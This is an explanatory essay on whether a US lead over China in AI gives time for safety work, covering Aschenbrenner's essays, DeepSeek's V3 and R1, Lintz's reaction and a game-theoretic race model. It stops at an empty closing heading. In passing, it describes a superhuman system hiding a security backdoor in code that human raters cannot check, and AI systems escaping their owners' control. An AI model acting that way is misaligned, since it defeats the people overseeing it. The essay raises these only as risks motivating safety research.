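# How DeepSeek's early 2025 releases affected the argument that a US lead in AI is a safety margin

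## Why would a US lead in AI make the technology safer?

Some people who worry about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have argued that the United States should stay well ahead of China in developing it. They reasoned that only a country with a comfortable lead could slow down at the critical moment to make its most powerful systems safe. In December 2024 and January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released two language models, V3 and R1, which came close to the leading American models at a low reported cost, and the American lead looked much smaller. Some observers concluded that the US no longer had time to spare for safety. Others concluded that limits on selling advanced chips to China had become more urgent, and still others that the US should go faster.

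A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Building one takes a very large amount of compute, or processing power, which in practice depends on how many AI chips a developer has and how good they are. The US restricts the sale of the best chips to China through export controls. Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend.

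The US lead in AI is the time between the release of the best Chinese model and the earlier release of an equally capable US model. For example, OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Yi-Large, a model from a Chinese start-up, seemed to reach the same class on a public leaderboard more than a year later, though this is only one comparison. The safety margin is the part of the lead that the leader can use for slower, more careful work without losing first place.

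### Aschenbrenner's argument

The best-known version of the argument comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had spent a year on alignment research at OpenAI and who published a series of essays, *Situational Awareness*, in June 2024. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how the US government might secure AI research, calls the essays influential and credits them with bringing the idea of a "Manhattan Project" for AI into the mainstream. Aschenbrenner thinks that superintelligence, meaning AI vastly smarter than any person, could arrive by the end of the decade. His case for a lead comes down to four steps:

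1. Making very capable AI safe takes time, and some of that time has to come late, when the dangerous systems exist or nearly exist.
2. A developer with a rival close behind will not take that time.
3. A developer with a distant rival can take it and still finish first.
4. So a larger lead is safer.

Aschenbrenner argues that safety takes time because the current method of alignment will stop working. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a system's outputs, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned good ratings. This works only while the raters can judge what they see. In the essay *Superalignment*, he imagines a superhuman system that writes a million lines of code in a programming language it invented. A human rater would have no idea whether the code hid a security backdoor. OpenAI, his former employer, held the same view, writing, "Currently, we don't have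 a solution for steering or controlling a potentially superintelligent AI".

Aschenbrenner believes that researchers can make advanced AI systems trustworthy if they have time to test methods, watch them fail and repair them. He fears an intelligence explosion, a hypothesised period in which AI systems take over AI research and their capabilities rise rapidly. Developers might then go from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman systems in under a year, and the first serious failure they met could be a catastrophe. He therefore wants developers to have the option of delaying by six months during the explosion, or of moving a large share of compute from making systems more capable to making them trustworthy.

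The claim that a close rival makes developers careless predates these essays. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, built a simple game-theoretic model in which several teams race to build the first transformative AI and each can gain speed by skimping on precautions. At the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice, more teams and more enmity between them can raise the risk of disaster, especially if taking risks counts for more than skill. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic implications of openness in AI development*, applied the point to publishing: open source code and open science could tighten the race until winning became incompatible with "any safety method that incurs a delay or limits performance". *Information Hazards in AI Races* adds that races tend to be more dangerous when a small lead gives a large chance of victory.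 None of this is evidence about how real companies behave, because the models assume that teams will trade safety for speed and show when that trade is most tempting.

Aschenbrenner writes that with a two-month lead, the US would have "no margin at all for safety" and would race through the intelligence explosion for fear that China was doing the same. With a two-year lead, it could "cash in" parts of the lead for safety. In *Lock Down the Labs*, another essay in the series, he lists what he would use the lead for: six extra months of alignment research, time to have AI systems work on defences against newly invented weapons, and time for people to make decisions at a human pace.

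He calls the obvious alternative, an international safety treaty, fanciful. He argues that any government that took superintelligence seriously enough to sign would also believe that falling a few months behind might mean staying behind for good. Each side would therefore be tempted to cheat and would expect the other to cheat. Arms control in the 1980s left the US and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each, so a secret crash programme on either side would have changed little. Disarmament to very low levels, or during rapid technical change, lacks this protection, and he cites the naval treaties after the First World War as an example of such limits making things less stable. He proposes instead that, once it is clear that the US will win, it offer China non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for rules on safety and against proliferation.

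His objection is strongest against a treaty that asks both sides to stop. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, also expected formal treaties to be very difficult. But Schmidt, who was in informal talks with Chinese counterparts at the time, told Nathan Gardels in the interview *Mapping AI's Rapid Advance* that the two governments could at least agree on a "no-surprise rule", under which each would tell the other before training something completely new. Neither side would give up its position by keeping such a rule, so each would be less tempted to break it.

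### The military and political case

The safety argument often appears alongside another reason for wanting a lead, military and political power. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to be decisive in war. He gives the Gulf War of 1991 as a comparison, in which a coalition with a technological advantage of twenty or thirty years destroyed the Iraqi army in a hundred-hour ground campaign and lost 292 people. He thinks a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could matter as much, and might even let the leading country find and destroy an enemy's nuclear forces. He also fears that a dictatorship with obedient robotic police and soldiers could never fall.

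A reader can accept all of this and still think alignment is easy. If AI systems did exactly what their owners wanted, who owned them would matter just as much, perhaps more. The safety argument also depends on the claim that systems may escape their owners' control unless someone takes the time to prevent it.

The military and safety arguments for a US lead are connected, because fear of the other side's victory makes a close race reckless. But they conflict over how to use the lead, since someone who wants military superiority has a reason to keep every month of it, and safety requires giving up some of those months just when, by the military argument, they matter most.

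### How much of a lead is usable

A leader cannot spend the whole of its lead. It will insist on keeping some distance from its rival, and it will lose some through theft and copying. So:

usable margin = lead − reserve − losses to theft and copying

Aschenbrenner gives no figure for the reserve, so this estimate assumes six months for a confident leader and one month for a leader with little choice. His essays do allow a rough estimate of the losses. He thinks stealing the algorithmic secrets of American labs would help China as much as a computing cluster at least ten times larger. He also estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves by about half an order of magnitude a year, a little over a factor of three, and that the growth of compute is about equally important. A tenfold gain then equals about two years of algorithmic progress, or about one year of overall progress, so the estimated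 loss is twelve months.

| Case | Lead (months) | Reserve | Losses | Usable margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long lead, secrets kept | 24 | 6 | 0 | 18 |
| Long lead, algorithmic secrets stolen | 24 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| Long lead, finished model stolen | 24 | 6 | 24 | none |
| Short lead, secrets kept | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Short lead, half of it lost to copying | 2 | 1 | 1 | none |

A two-year lead is long enough for the six-month delay that Aschenbrenner wants, but if the algorithms leak, it is long enough for exactly one such delay. A two-month lead is too short, even with perfect security and a reserve of only one month. A leader can also slow down instead of stopping. Working at half speed for a year uses up six months of the lead, and working at half speed for two months uses up one, so even a short lead allows a little caution.

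The row with the stolen model shows why Aschenbrenner cares so much about security. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights. If China stole the weights of a system able to do AI research, it could begin its own intelligence explosion at once, however far behind it had been. *America's Superintelligence Project* asserts that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated all the frontier labs already. If that is true, the US is in the second row at best.

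Rivals can copy AI advances without spying. In a written statement that Senator Chuck Schumer's office published, Schmidt put mid-tier models about eighteen months to two years behind the frontier, so one company's newest discovery becomes broadly available around the world within a few years. He told Gardels that essentially all the work he saw on a recent visit to China had started from Western models that anyone could download. A lead of this kind shrinks unless the leader keeps advancing, so a pause would reduce it.

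### What the argument depends on

How much a lead improves safety depends on how hard alignment is. The margin is unnecessary if alignment is easy, and if it takes decades, two years will not help much more than two months. The lead matters between these extremes, where some months of extra work make a dangerous system safe. Aschenbrenner's belief that the problem is solvable but urgent puts him in that range. Even there, some months may help more than others. According to Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development*, Nick Bostrom has more recently argued that safety research will progress fastest just after a powerful system first exists, when researchers can study the real thing, and that the gains will then shrink. He favours a pause of weeks to months at that point. If he is right, the first two months of margin would improve safety far more than the last two, and Aschenbrenner's "no margin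 at all" is too pessimistic.

The speed of progress near the end also matters. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner estimates that companies could run the equivalent of 100 million automated researchers, which could fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. He concedes several obstacles. The researchers would have to share limited compute for their experiments, which he considers the most important constraint, and the last tenth of a researcher's job may be hard to automate, which he thinks would cause a delay of a couple of years. He therefore claims only a tenfold acceleration from a millionfold increase in effort.

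If AI progressed at ten times its normal pace, two months would bring twenty months of ordinary progress. A tiny lead could then be decisive, and a leader who knew exactly where its rival stood might be content to hold only a tiny part of its lead in reserve. But if the leader misjudged the gap and paused for six months with a rival two months behind, the rival would end up four months ahead, the equivalent of more than three years at today's speed. If progress stays closer to its normal pace, a misjudged pause would lose the leader much less ground, and safety research would have years to proceed alongside AI development.

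The weakest point, to my mind or anyone's who reads the essays closely, is whether the leader would slow down.

Aschenbrenner himself writes that no lab has yet shown much willingness to make serious sacrifices for safety. A larger lead lets a developer be more careful, but the developer can instead use it to make money or get further ahead. Several competing American companies build frontier models, and one that stops for six months loses ground to the others long before it loses any to China. Aschenbrenner calls security a tragedy of the commons because a measure that slows one lab by 10 per cent may be bad for that lab but good for the country. The same is true of delaying a model for safety. A national lead therefore becomes a safety margin only if the companies slow down together or the government makes them.

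The leader must also know that it is ahead. *Information Hazards in AI Races* finds that teams compete less when they learn they are far apart, but may start cutting corners on safety when they learn they are close. If both countries lock down their labs, as Aschenbrenner urges the US to do, each will know less about the other, and even a cautious government may assume the worst and race anyway.

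The rival might also try to stop the leader. Aschenbrenner noted that states would have a strong incentive to disable an enemy's computing clusters before it gained a permanent lead. Fortune (2025) reported that Schmidt and his co-authors later argued that any state's aggressive bid for sole control of AI would provoke preventive sabotage by the others, a situation they named Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Aschenbrenner takes the danger of sabotage as a reason to offer China a deal once the US is clearly winning, but it is also a reason to doubt that a leader could pause for six months undisturbed.

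### What people thought the lead was in 2024

In 2024 informed people on both sides put the US lead at about two years. Joe Tsai, the chairman of the Chinese technology group Alibaba, said in a podcast on 3 April that Chinese companies were "possibly two years behind" and that the chip restrictions had "definitely affected" them (Le, 2024, *Chinese firms lag behind US peers in AI development 'by two years'*). Schmidt gave Gardels the same figure in May, and described the chip controls as a tax that made Chinese development slower and more expensive but not impossible. Both figures were impressions, and neither man said which models he was comparing. Aschenbrenner's Yi-Large comparison, given in a footnote, suggested a shorter gap.

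Schmidt also gave different accounts of how much a two-year lead meant. He told Gardels that two years was "not very far away", but Analytics India Magazine quoted him as calling a lead of two or three years "an eternity" at the AI Expo for National Competitiveness. In a Bloomberg interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition*, he later said that he had been wrong about a gap of two to two and a half years, and named Alibaba's Qwen among the Chinese models that had caught up or come very close.

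Some people in the AI safety community had gone further and disregarded China. The forum post *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI* collects several such remarks, including one by Connor Leahy, a prominent campaigner against the race to build superhuman AI, that there was no appreciable risk from non-Western countries. Leahy replied that he had said it on a podcast two years earlier, when only American companies were driving the race, and that the world had since got worse. Other commenters defended the remaining predictions, most of which were about whether China's government wanted to race, not how far behind its companies were.

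Aschenbrenner rated Chinese models as comparable at best to those of second-tier American labs, and he expected Western labs to stay well ahead by default. But he thought China had a clear way to compete by outbuilding the US and stealing its algorithms. China could already make chips at the 7-nanometre scale, the generation of Nvidia's A100, and he judged Huawei's version only two to three times worse for the money than an equivalent Nvidia chip. He expected power to be the tightest constraint on the largest clusters, and China had added roughly as much electricity capacity in a decade as the US had in total. He warned that the algorithms would leak within 12 to 24 months unless the labs tightened their security. He gave little weight to the possibility of a Chinese company closing much of the gap with efficient methods of its own, on the chips it already had, which is what DeepSeek claimed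 to have done six months later.

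## What did DeepSeek release, and what did it show about the US lead?

High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that used AI in its trading, set up DeepSeek in 2023 as a separate laboratory in Hangzhou. Liang Wenfeng, one of the fund's founders, runs the laboratory. DeepSeek releases its models as open weights, so anyone can download the trained parameters and run or modify them.

DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose language model, in December 2024. R1 followed on 20 January 2025, the day of Donald Trump's inauguration. R1 is a reasoning model, trained with reinforcement learning to work through a long chain of thought before answering. OpenAI had released the first prominent model of this type, o1-preview, only the previous September.

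The public reaction came a week after DeepSeek released R1 and a month after it released V3. DeepSeek's app rose to the top of the App Store, and on Monday 27 January the Nasdaq fell 3.1 per cent. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost 17 per cent of its market value, or about $600 billion, according to Platformer's *Four big reasons to worry about DeepSeek*. Investors had read that DeepSeek trained V3 for less than $6 million. If a strong model needed so little compute, American technology companies might not need the data centres they planned to spend tens of billions of dollars on that year.

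### How DeepSeek made V3 cheap

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. An ordinary model uses all of its parameters for every token. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Its design, called a mixture of experts, contains many small networks, the experts, and a router that scores them against each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. The model can hold as much information as a very large network while doing roughly the computing of a much smaller one.

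If the router sends most tokens to a few experts, the chips that hold those experts become a bottleneck while the others sit idle, which can undo the saving. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven loads to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert a bonus that affects only which experts the router chooses. After every training step, the system lowers the bonus of overloaded experts and raises that of underused ones.

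Another technique saves memory, mostly when the model is running. To produce each new token, a model uses all the earlier ones, and for each of them it keeps two sets of numbers in memory: keys, which help it find the relevant tokens, and values, which hold the information it takes from them. This key-value cache grows with the length of the text. DeepSeek's models store one short compressed vector for each token and rebuild most of the keys and values from it, so the cache uses far less memory.

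They also did much of the training arithmetic with eight-bit numbers, which save time and memory, and scheduled data transfers between chips to run during computation so that the chips spent little time waiting. These were engineering improvements to a known kind of model. DeepSeek had already tested the mixture-of-experts design and the compressed cache in V2, its previous model.

### What the $6 million paid for

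DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, chips that Nvidia had designed to stay within the first US export controls. Pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text, covered 14.8 trillion tokens and took just under two months, or 2.664 million chip-hours. Teaching the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000 chip-hours, and the final training to make it a useful assistant took 5,000. DeepSeek then assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour:

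2.788 million chip-hours × $2 = $5.576 million

The figure is therefore an estimated rental bill for one successful training run. DeepSeek said alongside the figure that it leaves out earlier research and the experiments on designs, algorithms and data. Heim and Huang, two AI policy analysts writing in the newsletter ChinaTalk, said it also leaves out the costs of staff time, data acquisition and infrastructure.

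The chips were probably the largest omission. Press reports said DeepSeek had 50,000 chips of the same generation. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, an American competitor of DeepSeek, estimated in his late January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that these would have cost about $1 billion. If the reports were right, the V3 run used about 4 per cent of the company's chips for two months. Amodei concluded that DeepSeek's total spending was "not vastly different" from that of the US labs. He noted that outsiders can verify V3's size but not how many tokens it was trained on, though he accepted DeepSeek's figure for the sake of argument.

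Many people compared the $6 million, which covered only DeepSeek's last training run, with the hundreds of millions that American chief executives had mentioned. US companies have never published their actual training costs, and Just Security's *What DeepSeek Really Changes About AI Competition* suggests that the executives' figures probably also included hardware, salaries and research.

### How DeepSeek turned V3 into R1

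DeepSeek's researchers began with the base version of V3, which had gone through pre-training only. They described the next steps in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). They first built an experimental model, R1-Zero, by giving the base model problems in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a computer could check. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem, and a program rewarded the answers that were correct and in the right format. The training algorithm then compared each answer with the rest of its group:

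advantage = (reward − group's average reward) ÷ group's standard deviation

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one 0, and four of the sixteen are correct. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong answer about −0.58. Training makes answers like the correct ones more likely and answers like the wrong ones less likely, and it limits how far the model can change in one update. The researchers never showed R1-Zero an example of good reasoning.

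Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its answers grew longer as it learned to check its work and try other approaches. At one point in training, the model abruptly began to use the word "wait" much more often when it reconsidered a step, according to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed version published in *Nature* in September.

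R1-Zero's answers also mixed English and Chinese and were hard to read, and the model did poorly at writing and general questions. To make R1, the researchers trained the base model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning and repeated the reinforcement learning. They then trained it on about 800,000 more examples, most of them correct solutions the model itself had produced, and ran a final round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

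DeepSeek did not say in January what it had cost to train R1 from its base model, V3. The supplement to the *Nature* paper gave the first figure, $294,000, as CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* reported. R1-Zero accounted for $202,000, R1 for $82,000 and producing training data for $10,000. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* noted that this came on top of the roughly $6 million for the base model. Like the V3 figure, the $294,000 is a rental estimate at $2 per chip-hour, and it leaves out trials run on a smaller model. Amodei had guessed in January that making R1 out of V3 was "probably very cheap". By DeepSeek's account, it added about 5 per cent to the cost of V3.

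DeepSeek compared both models with the leading American ones. The scores below are percentages of tasks done correctly.

| Test | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | V3 | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3 | 16.0 | 39.2 | 79.2 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (doctoral-level science) | 49.9 | 65.0 | 59.1 | 75.7 | 71.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 38.8 | 50.8 | 42.0 | 48.9 | 49.2 |
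| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 16.0 | 45.3 | 49.6 | 61.7 | 53.3 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 38.2 | 28.4 | 24.9 | 47.0 | 30.1 |

R1 equalled o1 in mathematics, came close in science and fell well short on obscure facts. V3 beat GPT-4o on four of the five tests but was almost nine points behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet on real software problems, and R1 did not quite close that gap. DeepSeek said it had done little reinforcement learning on software tasks because checking a fix takes a long time. R1 improved most where a program could mark the answers quickly.

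DeepSeek ran these tests itself, but took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China. It searched its training data for passages that matched the test questions and removed them, but conceded that this would miss paraphrases. Some outside evidence came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. By 24 January, R1 shared first place there with o1 and a Google model, after the site adjusted for differences in style.

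### Was V3 unusually cheap?

The cost of training a model of a given quality had been falling for years, so the useful comparison is between V3's cost and what a model of its quality should have cost by the end of 2024. Amodei worked this out in three steps:

1. He guessed that the cost of a given level of quality was falling about fourfold a year. A 2020 paper by his team had put the gain from better algorithms at 1.68-fold a year, but he believed that progress had sped up since, and the older figure also left out better hardware.
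2. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months before he wrote, so an equally good model should by then have cost three to four times less.
3. V3 was worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. He put the difference at a factor of two in training cost, which he thought generous to DeepSeek.

He multiplied four by two and concluded that it would have been normal for V3 to cost one-eighth as much as the American models. He said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train but declined to give an exact figure. If that means $20 million to $50 million, V3 was 3.6 to 9 times cheaper. He judged V3 to be "on-trend at best and probably not even that".

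Amodei's conclusion needs some caution. He runs a competitor, and in the same essay he was defending export controls he had called for a few weeks earlier. All the important inputs are his own estimates, and only Anthropic knows what Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost. The factor of eight also assumes a full year between the models, but by his own dates the training runs were only 7 to 10 months apart. The table shows how much the answer depends on such choices. The last column gives the cost that Claude 3.5 Sonnet must have exceeded for V3 to beat the trend.

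| Assumptions | Normal saving | V3 beats the trend if Sonnet cost more than |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's: fourfold a year, one year, V3 twice as bad | 8 times | $45 million |
| The same, with 7 to 10 months between training runs | 4.5 to 6.3 times | $25–35 million |
| Cost halves every eight months, one year, V3 twice as bad | 5.7 times | $32 million |
| Fourfold a year, one year, V3 equally good | 4 times | $22 million |

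"A few tens of millions" could fall on either side of any of these thresholds, so V3 may have been somewhat ahead of the trend or somewhat behind it. Amodei's claim that it was probably behind rests on a cost he did not disclose. But even if Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $50 million and V3 was just as good, DeepSeek was only a little over twice as efficient as the trend predicted. The popular story that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what cost American companies billions was wrong by a far larger factor.

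In a separate estimate, Just Security combined the halving every eight months in the third row, which counts only improvements in algorithms, with the falling cost of computing. It estimated that the final training run for a model at the level of GPT-4 should have cost about $3 million by early 2025, roughly half of what DeepSeek reported for V3. This makes $6 million look unremarkable, though it does not show that V3 was inefficient, because DeepSeek was aiming higher than the original GPT-4. Just Security was less sure about R1, which DeepSeek sold at about 4 per cent of the price of o1. It thought that DeepSeek might be leading in the efficiency of reasoning models, though Google had not published prices for its own.

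The trend also explains why Amodei found the fall in Nvidia's shares "baffling". When a method halves the cost of training, a company can train the same model for half the money or a better one for the same money. He argued that AI companies nearly always choose the better model, because more capable models are worth so much, and that spending on chips would therefore keep rising. He did consider V3 new in one respect, because it was the first time a Chinese company had been the one to demonstrate the expected fall in cost.

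### Had the lead shrunk?

Going by release dates, R1 left the US with very little lead in reasoning models. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 and the full o1 in December, so DeepSeek took four months to match the first and less than two to match the second in mathematics. It had already published results from a preview of R1 in November. According to Platformer, rivals in the days of GPT-3 needed months or longer to work out what OpenAI had done, and the techniques might take a year to reach free models.

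DeepSeek also published its methods. OpenAI had shown users only o1's final answers, but R1 showed its full chain of thought, and DeepSeek's paper described a training recipe that anyone with a strong base model could use. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that "DeepSeek means AI proliferation is guaranteed." But publication also helps the leaders. Amodei expected American labs to adopt any efficiency methods they had not already found and use them in much larger training runs.

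V3 also showed that Chinese engineers could do original work at a high level. DeepSeek trained it from scratch, whereas nearly all the work Schmidt had seen in China started from Western models. Amodei set aside reports that the company had also distilled Western models, or learned from their outputs, and called its engineering innovations genuine and impressive. The tighter security that Aschenbrenner wanted at American labs would do little to stop a talented team that closed the gap with its own methods.

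There were also good reasons to think the lead had shrunk less than it seemed. R1 matched the best reasoning model OpenAI was selling, but OpenAI had already announced a stronger one, o3, in December. Heim and Huang argued that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic kept significant capabilities private while Chinese companies published theirs, so comparing public models made the gap look smaller than it was. Outsiders could not tell by how much. Platformer added that American companies had moved on to agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer, and OpenAI had released one to some of its customers the week before. The newsletter thought a Chinese company was more likely to be a fast follower, waiting for a good American agent and copying it, than to build one first.

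In remarks that Heim and Huang quoted, Liang said that Chinese developers needed twice as much computing power to get the same results, and four times as much once a twofold gap in data efficiency was included. If costs fall fourfold a year, as Amodei guessed, that handicap amounts to a lag of about a year. But Liang was describing how efficiently Chinese developers used compute, and V3's cost suggests that DeepSeek had closed much of that gap by the time the world noticed the company. He also described a problem that was harder to solve through engineering, saying, "Our problem has never been funding; it's the embargo on high-end chips."

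Amodei's main reason for discounting R1 was that reinforcement learning for reasoning was new. All the companies were still spending little on it, and raising the budget from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains. Several companies with a strong base model could therefore make a good reasoning model, but he predicted that this would "rapidly cease to be true" once the leaders were spending hundreds of millions. The $294,000 that DeepSeek later reported fits his account of low early spending but does not confirm his prediction.

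In the forum discussion *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, one commenter found it strange that Amodei never mentioned R1-Zero, which the organisers of the ARC Prize, a competition built around a test of abstract reasoning, considered significantly more important than R1. If a model can learn to reason without human examples, a follower does not need a large stock of them to catch up. However, R1-Zero also supports Amodei's point about scale. DeepSeek says the method requires hard questions, a reliable way to check answers and enough compute, and the US had much more compute.

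### How long the lead seemed in early 2025

Amodei summed up V3 as a model close to the performance of American models "7-10 months older". He was comparing training dates. Anthropic trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the first months of 2024, and DeepSeek trained V3 in November and December. He added that Claude was still notably ahead on many tests, so by his account the gap between Claude and an equally good DeepSeek model would be longer. The gap between public releases was shorter, at six months, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024. Another estimate that winter, from within the AI safety community, put China 3 to 12 months behind, with the caveat that US companies' private models made the figure unclear.

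| Estimate | Lead | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Tsai and Schmidt, spring 2024 | about 24 months | general impressions |
| Amodei, January 2025 | 7–10 months | training dates of V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| AI safety community, early 2025 | 3–12 months | overall judgement after R1 |
| Release dates, V3 | 6 months | V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Release dates, R1 | 4 months | R1 and o1-preview |

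The US lead was probably already much shorter than two years when Schmidt and Tsai described it, so the drop to less than one year was smaller than their figures imply. If the lead had been 24 months in May 2024, when Schmidt gave that figure, and 7 to 10 months at the end of January 2025, Chinese developers would have covered 22 to 25 months of American progress in eight months, about three times the American pace. A follower can move faster than a leader because it knows what works. But V3 was the product of ordinary improvements on V2, at a cost close to the existing trend, and nothing about it suggests a sudden tripling of speed.

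Much of the evidence was also available before the crash. Aschenbrenner's own footnote about Yi-Large implied a gap of not much more than a year. V3's cost had been public for a month when investors reacted to it, and Amodei wrote that Anthropic had certainly taken notice when V3 came out. Platformer wrote that AI companies already knew most of this, and that many investors were "catching up to these basic facts at the same time".

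Chinese companies took more than a year to match GPT-4, but DeepSeek matched o1-preview in four months. Reasoning models were cheap to make at that stage, but that accounts for only part of the narrowing in the US lead.

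## Why did some conclude that the US could no longer count on a safety margin?

On 28 January 2025, the day after Nvidia's shares fell, Alex Lintz posted *The Game Board has been Flipped* (2025) on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, where much of the AI safety community discusses strategy. He urged people worried about catastrophe from AI to rethink what they were working on. DeepSeek was only one of his reasons. He also thought that powerful AI would arrive sooner than most people had expected, and that many plans for governing it had implicitly assumed another Democratic administration. But he thought the recent news had undermined every plan in which the US used a large lead over China to slow down and work on safety.

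### Lintz's argument

Lintz had thought the US was about two years ahead, but after R1 he put the gap at 3 to 12 months. That would still leave a safety margin. If the US kept its secrets and held one month of its lead in reserve, it could delay for 2 to 11 months, which at the upper end is enough for the six-month delay that Aschenbrenner wanted. The rest of Lintz's argument is that the US could not expect to keep even that lead.

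He began with how easily DeepSeek had reproduced o1. Several ways of using reinforcement learning to improve a language model seemed to work about equally well, so he inferred that companies could reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, without any brilliant insight. A company can hold a lead for years by keeping a rare discovery secret, but not by trying an obvious idea a few months before its rivals.

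Lintz thought that other developers could easily copy R1 too, since DeepSeek had published its method and weights. He noted that DeepSeek's stated goal was to release AGI just as openly, and admitted he had not begun to work out what that would mean. He thought it would at least make third countries far more important. If the American government paused, it would have to consider every well-funded laboratory, in any country, that could download the latest open model. Lintz saw some benefit in the open release, because alignment researchers could now use a model close to the frontier to speed up their work.

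Theft could remove what was left of the lead. Lintz thought the US was unlikely to stop China or Russia from stealing model weights any time soon, because the necessary security was expensive and technically difficult. He advised people to give much less weight to any plan that depended on security measures five or more years away.

Finally, Lintz argued that export controls on chips "may not have enough time to bite". The controls work slowly, widening the gap in compute each year that China cannot buy the best chips. He thought AGI might arrive in less than five years, and that China might already have enough compute to build it, or might have enough within two years.

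He called this a small change of view and still considered control over compute very important. More compute still produced a better model, and DeepSeek had named compute as a constraint. Reasoning models also take a lot of compute to run because they produce long chains of thought. A country with fewer chips could run fewer automated researchers, so the controls might matter most after AGI, when AI systems began to improve themselves. If so, the US could have a short lead on the way to AGI and a longer one during the intelligence explosion, when Aschenbrenner wanted to use the lead.

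Lintz therefore concluded that the US was less likely to win a race alone and impose rules on everyone else, and that an international agreement was "far more important than we'd thought". He was unsure whether recent events had made an agreement more likely. He thought Donald Trump might be better placed than a Democrat to sign a treaty with China, just as Richard Nixon's anti-communist record had protected him when he went to Beijing, but he did not know whether Trump would want to.

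He hedged his other claims too. American companies kept their best models private, so the gap of 3 to 12 months was uncertain, and he thought a Google reasoning model might beat R1 on most measures. He could not tell whether China would overtake the US if the US slowed down or would stay a little behind however fast the US went. He doubted that anyone would ever know this well enough to convince decision-makers. This uncertainty weakens the safety margin about as much as the shorter gap does, because a government that cannot rule out being overtaken will act as if it has no time to spare, even when it has several months.

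Lintz's argument is weakest on copying, because it generalises from a single case. That case came during the cheap early stage of reasoning models, which Amodei expected to end soon.

One reader of the post suggested that the companies could create a margin among themselves. The first to build an AI able to improve itself would share it with the others, and they would all spend a year using it for alignment research. Another reader objected that this relied on the companies that had done most to create the danger. The reply was that the same was true of the nuclear powers in the Cold War. Neither reader asked whether the companies would still be ahead of China after a year. On Lintz's estimate, that year would use up the whole lead.

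### What a close rival does to caution

In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues built a mathematical model of how a lead affects the leader's caution. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The project then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e* to a losing team, where *e* is enmity, so at an enmity of 1 it is as bad as a disaster.

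Suppose that both teams know each other's capability and that the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake, the follower must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's safety, so winning this way is worth about *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The follower has no reason to overtake as long as:

*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which means *s* ≤ Δ ÷ *e*

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ ÷ *e* or 1, whichever is smaller. Full safety lowers the leader's score by one point, so a lead of 0.2 equals a fifth of that reduction. The table gives the probability of disaster.

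| Lead | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 60% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 90% | 75% |

If two rivals are bitter enemies, the leader can spend only as much time on safety as the length of its lead. If there is less enmity between them, it can spend longer, because the follower would rather see a careful rival win than win recklessly itself. Halving the enmity does as much for safety as doubling the lead. If the US lead fell from 24 months to 8, as estimates from before and after R1 roughly suggest, enmity would have to fall to a third of its old level to make up for it.

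The number of teams also matters. With enmity at 1 and each team's capability drawn at random between 0 and 1, the probability of disaster is 67 per cent for two teams and 83 per cent for five. Open weights bring more teams into the race, so by this reasoning R1 increased the danger in two ways.

These percentages are not forecasts, because they come from a model with a single round in which every precaution slows a team down and the teams cannot negotiate. Still, the model shows why someone who had just lost faith in the American lead might turn to diplomacy. Armstrong and colleagues suggested reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging rival projects.

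### A tie as a reason to stop

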